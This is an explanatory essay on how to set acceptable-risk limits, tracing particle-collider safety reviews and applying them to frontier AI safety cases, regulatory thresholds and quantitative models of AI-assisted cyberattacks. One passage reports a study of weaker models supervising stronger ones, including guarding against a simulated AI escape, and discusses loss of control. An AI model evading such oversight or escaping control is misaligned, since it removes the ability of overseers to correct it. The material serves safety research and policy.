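The well-known limit of three in a million for the first atomic test comes from a weak source. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, for the Sunday newspaper supplement The American Weekly. By her account, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe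 told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected the article.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was applying a risk threshold, but no argument for it survives. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought the war justified the risk, but the public could not object at the time because it first heard of the limit 14 years later.

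### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Newspapers asked whether this could destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet, if one could exist, might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

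Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to produce them. The four thought each condition unlikely.

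They also used the cosmic-ray argument, which treats nature as having already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles that strike stars, moons and one another. For example, some people feared that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy the universe. About $10^{47}$ comparable natural collisions have occurred close enough for the effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years. The chance that RHIC would cause such a disaster is therefore at most about

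$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2 \times 10^{-36}$$

The argument is weaker for strangelets. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at great speed, so a strangelet made there might break up before it came to rest, whereas a head-on collision between two beams in a collider could produce one that is almost motionless. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and eventually destroy them, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often such strangelets can form.

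The bounds depend heavily on assumptions about how strangelets form. The last column gives each bound multiplied by the world's population at the time, about 6 billion.

| Evidence | Strangelets form in | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon survives | Collisions of iron nuclei, even at low energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Few stars explode | Collisions of very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
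| The Moon survives | Collisions of very heavy nuclei with iron, even at low energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon survives | Collisions of iron nuclei, only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The Moon survives | Collisions of very heavy nuclei with iron, only at RHIC's energy | No limit | 6 billion |

Jaffe and colleagues considered the first row the most realistic. They thought the bounds would fail only under bizarre or contrived assumptions, but conceded that observations alone provide no fully satisfactory limit.

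### How the physicists presented the bounds

Dar and colleagues said it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound on the risk of destroying the Earth works out to 2 in a billion per year. If the true risk equalled that bound, the Earth would have only a 37% chance of surviving 500 million years of operation.

The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake. According to Kent, it described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". He later guessed that it had mistaken evidence against certain destruction for evidence against a much smaller risk. If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against that possibility. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon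 would be one. The Moon would then survive with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so its survival is almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase, tightened these bounds tenfold and added that they were not trying to decide what upper limit was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised the collider, based partly on the first version.

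### Kent's criticism

Kent objected that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He accepted that a bound is only an upper limit and that the true risk might well be zero, but he argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to proceed even if the risk were that high. The supernova bound corresponded to an expected 120 deaths, and he doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly that many people. On the usual assumption that one disaster with many deaths is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the bound was no more acceptable than those certain deaths.

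He then derived a limit from an existing one. Under British rules for radioactive waste, he calculated, a risk of killing about five people should not exceed 1 in a million per year. Scaling this to 6 billion people gives

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ per year}$$

The supernova bound is about two million times higher than Kent's limit. Kent's scaling is the risk-neutral rule from the F-N curve ($\alpha = 1$). The Dutch slope ($\alpha = 2$) would lower the limit to less than 1 in $10^{24}$. Kent also suggested counting the roughly $10^{17}$ people who might live over the next billion years, which would lower his own limit to 1 in $10^{22}$.

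Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of research. Kent replied that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, and that benefits might justify a risk but could not make it negligible.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion per year. The supernova bound would narrowly fail even this test. Kent also rejected the principle, because the fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

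His own limit is debatable because it extends a rule about a few deaths to all of humanity. He also argues, independently of that limit, that society should agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

### CERN's review in words

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed the safety of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions have already equalled about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and $10^{31}$ in the visible universe.

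The main worry this time was microscopic black holes. Ellis and colleagues expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, because the process that would neutralise it depends on physics similar to that of Hawking radiation. Cosmic rays would then already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect in billions of years. If stable, neutral black holes could form, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

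The review concluded that black holes posed "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, mentioned a figure below $10^{-40}$ in a talk. By not giving a probability, CERN avoided the kind of calculation that had embarrassed Brookhaven, but it also left outsiders with no number to compare with a limit.

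### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability as low as $10^{-40}$ raises a problem that better physics cannot fully solve. Experts who calculate the chance of a catastrophe assume that their own argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated $P(X|A)$, but the public wants to know $P(X)$:

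$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, again 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A more precise calculation would hardly change this. Even if the report had estimated $10^{-40}$, the overall risk would be about the same.

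The correction matters only for very low estimates. If a report put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would barely change that figure. Doubts about a very low estimate also mostly raise it, because it can't fall much before reaching zero.

Ord and colleagues defend the 1 in 1,000 as optimistic. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

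- **Theory:** In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats it from within.
- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

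The NRC's category of completeness uncertainty covers some of this, but not a plain arithmetical slip.

The collider reviews also contained a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below $10^{-12}$ per year.

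### Replies to the flawed-argument formula

The weakest number in the example is $P(X|\neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A bad proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. With the other two numbers unchanged, the result depends almost entirely on this one:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
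| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Jaffe and colleagues had in effect argued for the lower rows, pointing out that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray bounds, even if real, would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Ord and colleagues reply that someone has to make that case explicitly. In their illustration, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. It is fair to ask the reviewers for that argument, but its absence does not show that the LHC was dangerous.

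Combining independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no weakness, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis behind CERN's review for using independent arguments. Its argument about charged black holes is especially useful because it covers the case in which black holes do not evaporate through Hawking radiation. Still, Kent cautions that observational bounds rely on theoretical assumptions, so observational and theoretical arguments can fail together.

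Critics also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. They also show that the chance of their own paper being wrong makes little difference, since a reader who gives them only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the one-in-a-billion figure to about one in 10 million.

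### The Compton constant and AI safety cases

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) call the probability that humans lose control of a superhuman AI the "Compton constant". They describe the Compton story as apocryphal and give his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one Kent reports. The name could also mislead, because Compton's three in a million was reportedly a limit on acceptable risk, whereas the Compton constant is an estimate of the risk. Engels and colleagues do not propose an acceptable level.

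They tested how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones in four games. At a fixed gap in general ability, they estimated that the supervisor would succeed 51.7% of the time when judging a debate and 9.4% of the time when guarding against a simulated escape. They acknowledge that the games are simplified, but hope that more realistic versions will let them estimate the constant. If society repeatedly takes a 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance that it is still in control falls to about half after 69 rounds.

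These failure rates are high enough to avoid the problem of tiny estimates, although the games could still be misleading in either direction. For AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise dismisses the worry about forbidding everything, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

The formula matters when a developer claims that its model is very safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. They define unacceptable risk, purely as an illustration, as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. How sure would a reader have to be of the argument to accept that the risk is lower than that?

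Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case on cyberattacks. It claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five, and the company shuts down the model within one more. Each needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, and a further assumption links the three, which makes seven components. If they are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

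$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve. A full safety case is much larger, and with 100 components the figure would be 99.95%.

Under this method, a developer who spells out more assumptions gets a lower score, even if the argument is more thorough. The method's inventors acknowledge this, and they advise using the scores to compare arguments, not as absolute probabilities. The components are also not really independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all three claims. In another study, 13 of the 19 safety practitioners interviewed had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

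Even 95% would not be enough for the illustrative limit. The remaining 5% chance of a flawed argument, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, must stay below 1 in 10 million per year:

$$0.05 \times P(X|\neg A) < 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(X|\neg A) < 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

The developer would therefore need separate reasons to believe that its model is unlikely to cause such an event even if its safety case is wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different kinds of argument and having outsiders look for flaws. They cite a case in which external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said they found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

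## Proposals to carry these limits over to frontier AI

In 2024, frontier AI companies did not appear to have any clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, according to Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers looked for general guidance on choosing such a limit and found none they considered good, so they compared the limits that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and hazardous materials transport. From these, they worked out what an AI developer or regulator could learn.

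### Three ways to find an acceptable level

One way to set a limit is to infer it from the risks people already take, an approach economists call revealed preference. Chauncey Starr, who later proposed a limit for nuclear power, applied it to technology in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, hunting and flying with the benefits people got from them. He estimated that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from ones imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

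The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted that behaviour shows what people accept. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, and the participants generally considered the current risks too high. People may take a risk because they don't know about it or have no safer choice. With AI, people have also had only a few years to reveal their preferences, and they have never experienced the worst harms.

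Copying another regulator's limit is easier than working out a new one, and most regulators seem to have done it. Koessler and colleagues think this may be why so many use the same limit on individual risk, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for that limit than it looks, because the regulators who copied it added no argument of their own.

AI may need a cost-benefit analysis instead, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Few regulators have tried this systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators started from aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships.

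Suppose, using invented numbers, that airlines earn $800 billion a year and 400 people die in accidents, or one for every $2 billion. At that rate, an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be allowed 25 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 330 million yearly chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth would use up the same allowance. If the company doubled its prices and kept its customers, its allowance would double too. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue also doesn't show whether the people in danger are the ones who benefit.

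Any such analysis requires value judgements about benefits, costs and errors. Greater benefits justify a laxer limit, but someone has to decide how many deaths a scientific advance is worth. Expensive safeguards can also justify a laxer limit, or the regulator can keep the limit fixed and apply ALARP below it, as in Britain. Because all the estimates are uncertain, any limit will sometimes block a safe model or let a dangerous one through, and a stricter limit makes the first error more common and the second less common. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms.

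### Letting risk limits inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues advise developers to set a risk threshold but to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Developers would use the risk threshold to help set the capability thresholds. In the strong justification for the hospital example, the developer did this by working back from a limit on deadly attacks to a level of hacking ability. The NRC uses its safety goals similarly, to judge its regulations rather than individual plants.

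Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Measuring every danger in the same unit also helps a developer avoid spending heavily on the smaller ones. Developers could do this with risk estimates alone, as they acknowledge, but a threshold makes it more likely that someone acts on the estimates. Regulators can also set the level of risk without prescribing safeguards that may soon be obsolete. But they need enough expertise to check each company's estimates, and may have to make their own.

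The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee all the consequences or be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that criminal and civil law handle the same problem by requiring more than causation. A regulator could limit the threshold to harms that stem directly from a model's development or use, which would include an attack by criminals but not the effects of unemployment. They think a threshold is most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company between the developer and the harm could be held accountable.

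Koessler and colleagues also suggest dividing an attack into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor, to counter companies' incentive to produce low estimates. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps an attacker come up with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one stage finds it harder to steer the total below the limit.

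Finally, people disagree about how much to value a life or future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, so society should start the discussion early.

They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because the risk estimates are unreliable. For example, a company that exceeds its threshold might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. It could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brought substantial benefits.

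That last option is risky when a company approves its own releases, because the company can always find some reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. The NRC gives plant owners this flexibility only when NRC staff review the decision. An AI developer could follow the same rule by letting only an outsider excuse a result above the threshold.

### What later proposals added

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out a more detailed procedure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the nonprofit SaferAI. A developer sets a risk tolerance, preferably in numbers, and translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection. To take invented numbers, the developer's filters might have to stop 99% of harmful requests once a model can break into a fifth of simulated hospital networks. The pairing matters because a capability threshold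 alone does not specify how well the safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues, also from SaferAI, later gave company frameworks low scores for risk tolerance, which shows that companies had mostly not set one, though the rest of the procedure depends on it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman and colleagues, came out of a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop with people from academia, industry, civil society and government. It covers eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and economic disruption. This range makes a single unit such as expected deaths much less useful, since discrimination can do great harm without killing anyone. The paper advises developers to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" while data are scarce.

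*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on an expert meeting in Oxford, recommends defining tiers by likelihood and severity wherever someone can estimate them. It identifies cyberattacks as the best candidate, because existing reporting systems record many attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, it recommends defining tiers by scenarios, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions below it. Developers should use capabilities only if scenarios don't work either.

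Caputo and colleagues also give a rule for the size of the safety margin, which the EU Code leaves to the developer. The margin should match the likely measurement error and grow as the tiers become more dangerous. Suppose a tier begins at a 1% yearly chance of a deadly attack, and past estimates have been wrong by up to a factor of three. A model with an estimated risk of 0.4% would belong in that tier, because its true risk could be 1.2%. The rule depends on a record of past errors, which hardly exists for the rarest harms.

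They describe two ways to choose safeguards for each tier. Under a risk budget, the company can pick any combination that lowers the risk enough, which encourages it to find cheaper methods. Alternatively, a regulator prescribes the safeguards regardless of cost. They think this may be better while the science is immature, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy outline from November, takes the prescriptive approach but gives no numbers. Within six months, federal agencies would publish AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The outline bases the hazard levels on the Department of Energy's categories for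 nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets for laboratories.

Both precedents let people decide which precautions to require largely without calculating how often an accident will happen. The Department of Energy classifies a facility mainly by how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm could spread if the material escaped. The CDC's four levels depend on factors such as how severe a disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

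The drawback is that the choice of safeguards implies a level of accepted risk without stating it. Hazards are also easier to identify in these fields than in AI. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, and a nuclear facility can measure its plutonium, but an AI developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the tests may miss some. Biosafety laboratories are also designed to contain pathogens, whereas AI companies sell access to their models.

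Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express company thresholds as expected harm. For cyberattacks, they used a benchmark of $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's SB 53. With their own illustrative inputs, they calculated that to meet that benchmark, safeguards would have to cut a highly capable model's exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in expected harm.

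The benchmark is a weak basis for a limit because the figure in SB 53 only defines the size of a single catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues recognise the mismatch and use the figure only as a reference point.

They also propose a minimum capability threshold that does not depend on the dollar calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Two models from April 2026 had already done so: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, no matter how many attempts fail.

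For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any quantitative minimum. Their work supports the warning by Koessler and colleagues about unreliable estimates, and it also shows how easily a developer can skip the step meant to connect the two kinds of threshold. The minimum for cyberattacks marks the point where a new ability appeared, and nobody derived it from an acceptable level of harm.

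### The limits applied to 8.2 billion people

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate, a year after the paper by Koessler and colleagues. Existing limits at least show what applying them directly to frontier AI would imply.

The commonest limit on individual risk is a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Frontier AI could affect anyone, so the limit would apply to the whole world population:

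$$10^{-6} \times 8.2 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}200 \text{ expected deaths per year}$$

A technology that killed 8,200 people every year, spread evenly over the world, would just meet this limit. A technology that normally killed nobody but had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone would also just meet it, because each person's risk is the same in both cases.

Limits on societal risk are meant to distinguish these cases. The British limit allows an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 5,000 years. If it is extended at a slope of −1, the allowed frequency of accidents with at least $N$ deaths is

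$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N} \text{ per year}$$

The table compares this with the individual limit and the steeper Dutch line, on the assumption that the event in each column is the only danger.

| Limit | Event that kills a million people | Event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of 1 in a million | Once in about 120 years | 1 in a million per year |
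| British line, slope −1 | Once in 100 million years | 1 in 820 billion per year |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | Once in $10^{15}$ years | 1 in $7 \times 10^{22}$ per year |

For extinction, the British line is 820,000 times stricter than the individual limit. Most of this gap arises because HSE set the societal limit for a single industrial site. It does not reflect a special aversion to disasters, because a slope of −1 is risk neutral. The line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from an accident of any one size, whether the site is next to a village or a city. The individual limit allows more deaths as more people are exposed. It would also allow 0.01 expected deaths a year if 10,000 people were exposed, but the world has 820,000 times as many people.

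(At Britain's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, the gap would be a hundred times wider.)

The extrapolation is doubtful because it stretches a judgement about accidents with 50 deaths to one with 164 million times as many, although HSE was unsure that the limit suited a burst dam. The result also depends on the starting judgement. If the limit had stayed at 500 deaths, as the advisory committee first proposed, it would allow ten times the risk of extinction. Kent's calculation for particle colliders, which started from a British rule on radioactive waste, would allow about 2,000 times less at today's population.

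The limit also changes meaning when it is applied to the whole world instead of a single site. Each of Britain's many major industrial sites has its own allowance, but it is not obvious whether the equivalent of a site is one model, one company or the whole AI industry. Under a neutral slope, extinction counts as 8.2 billion separate deaths, with nothing added for the loss of all future generations, so the extended line could be too lax as well as too strict.

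A developer also could not easily show that it met such a limit. The limit is so small that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument could be greater, as with the collider reviews.

The calculation still shows that a developer cannot justify its limit just by calling one in a million standard. That number may be reasonable for a danger that kills people in separate events. If everyone could die in the same event, the developer has to justify the chance it accepts of that event, much as regulators set a separate limit for large accidents.

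### Conditions for borrowing a limit

A borrowed limit is easier to defend if the two activities bring similar benefits. The NRC could compare nuclear power with coal because both produce electricity. AI has no such counterpart. Caputo and colleagues say its benefits are hard to predict and to compare with deaths, since nobody can say, for example, how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer. They would focus on harms until benefits can be measured better. This avoids guesswork, but it does not count people who might die because a useful model was delayed.

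Consent is another condition. People who use a chatbot have chosen to, but hospital patients have not agreed to the risk that a criminal will use it to attack their hospital. A developer might start from the risk of dying in British traffic, which was 1 in 16,800 per year in 1999. If it applied Starr's factor of 1,000 for imposed risks and assumed equal benefits, it would get a limit of about 1 in 17 million per year. The size of this correction is open to dispute, since HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Some rules also give extra protection to vulnerable people. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

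The unit of exposure has to fit the way the harm arises. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may suit AI companies' business cycle, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A developer could avoid this by counting all the harm from a year's releases, whenever it occurs, but it would still need to forecast harm in later years. The area covered also has to fit the harm. The NRC's goals concern people within a few miles of a plant, while a cyberattack can reach any computer connected to the internet.

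Lastly, someone has to divide the limit among different dangers. The American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total, which is about the same overall. A combined limit lets a company accept more of one danger if it reduces another. An AI developer with a combined limit could offset a higher risk of biological attacks by improving its protection against hackers.

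The division between companies is harder. Suppose ten developers share a limit of 1 in a million per year, and each divides its share equally among the EU Code's four compulsory risks:

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10 \times 4} = 2.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

Each developer may then add 1 in 40 million to a person's yearly risk of death from, for example, cyberattacks. If every developer used the full limit for every risk, the total would be 40 times too high, or 328,000 expected deaths a year. Caputo and colleagues criticise the usual focus on individual companies because society bears the risk from all of them together.

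Equal shares would be as arbitrary as aviation's equal division among 100 failures. A small company would get the same allowance as a large one, and everyone's share would shrink when a new competitor arrived. A careful developer may also reduce the total risk very little, because a criminal who is refused by nine models can use the tenth. Someone with authority over all the companies would have to set the total allowed risk and divide it among them, since no company can solve these problems by choosing a good limit for itself.

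### Who may set the limit

Starr observed in 1969 that people can apply their own values when they choose a risk, but a controlling body decides for them when the risk is imposed. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to make this decision, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. They want companies to set risk thresholds only as long as regulators do not.

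Caputo and colleagues agree that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts. They expect competing companies to be tempted to compromise on safety, especially with the most capable and dangerous systems. To find out which risks the public accepts, they suggest starting with its revealed preferences or surveys of the people affected. Fischhoff's results are a reason to prefer surveys, since his participants did not accept many of the risks they lived with.

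Survey questions can also be misleading if they ask about a risk on its own. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and his co-authors argue that people accept options, never a risk by itself. Suppose a public release carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, and a release to vetted users would bring nearly the same benefits at a tenth of that risk. Many people might reject the public release because a better option exists. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know the alternatives. Developers are needed to describe these options and their drawbacks, but that doesn't entitle them to choose for everyone else.

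Politicians and campaigners increasingly want governments to take over from developers in setting risk limits. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it found in British AI policy was the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. In the United States, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent the Senate a letter in September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asking it to let the government set binding safety standards. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them would require approval before every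 release of an advanced model.

A regulator with that power would need its own criterion for when a model is too dangerous. It might not justify that criterion well, as HSE showed when it changed its figure from 500 deaths to 50 without explaining why. But voters can remove a government whose limit they reject, a power they don't have over companies.

National governments also represent only some of the people at risk. Ministers who judged the danger at Canvey Island answered to the people living there. An American regulator that approved a model would be accepting a risk for 8.2 billion people, about 96% of whom live outside the United States. British law, by contrast, has little reach over the firms based in the United States and China that develop most of the leading models. The British committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and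 security in 2027.

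## Numerical risk models for AI-assisted attacks

A developer can apply a limit on harm, whoever sets it, only by estimating how much harm its model will do. For AI-assisted attacks, researchers combine separate estimates for the attacker's steps, much as nuclear analysts use event trees to combine estimates for equipment such as pumps and generators.

### A simple model of ransomware losses

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack two hospitals a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected loss is

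$$100 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times \$2\text{ million} = \$20\text{ million per year}$$

With help from an AI model, each group manages three attacks a year and 8% of them succeed:

$$100 \times 3 \times 0.08 \times \$2\text{ million} = \$48\text{ million per year}$$

The marginal risk is therefore $28 million a year. A developer that measured only the success rate would report a 60% increase, although losses had risen by 140%.

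The calculation assumes that every group can use the model. If safeguards kept 90 of the groups from using it, the model would add only $2.8 million. A developer with a limit of $7 million would need safeguards that stop three quarters of the groups.

### Scenarios, steps and a baseline

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They first combined types of attacker, target and method. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), counts 560 combinations in one such scheme. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seemed likely to help. The nine range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.

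The model then divides each scenario into a chain of steps. In a ransomware attack, criminals have to get into the network, extend their access, copy the data, encrypt it and demand payment. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated assuming the previous step worked. Ten steps that each succeed 76% of the time give an overall chance of 6.4%.

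Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But it can also leave things out. For example, a model based on a list of routes into a network excludes any route that nobody has listed, which an expert could allow for when estimating the overall chance of getting in.

The team next estimated the risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by one class of criminal group, it arrived at these figures:

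| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Groups | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Loss per success | About $0.8 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million |

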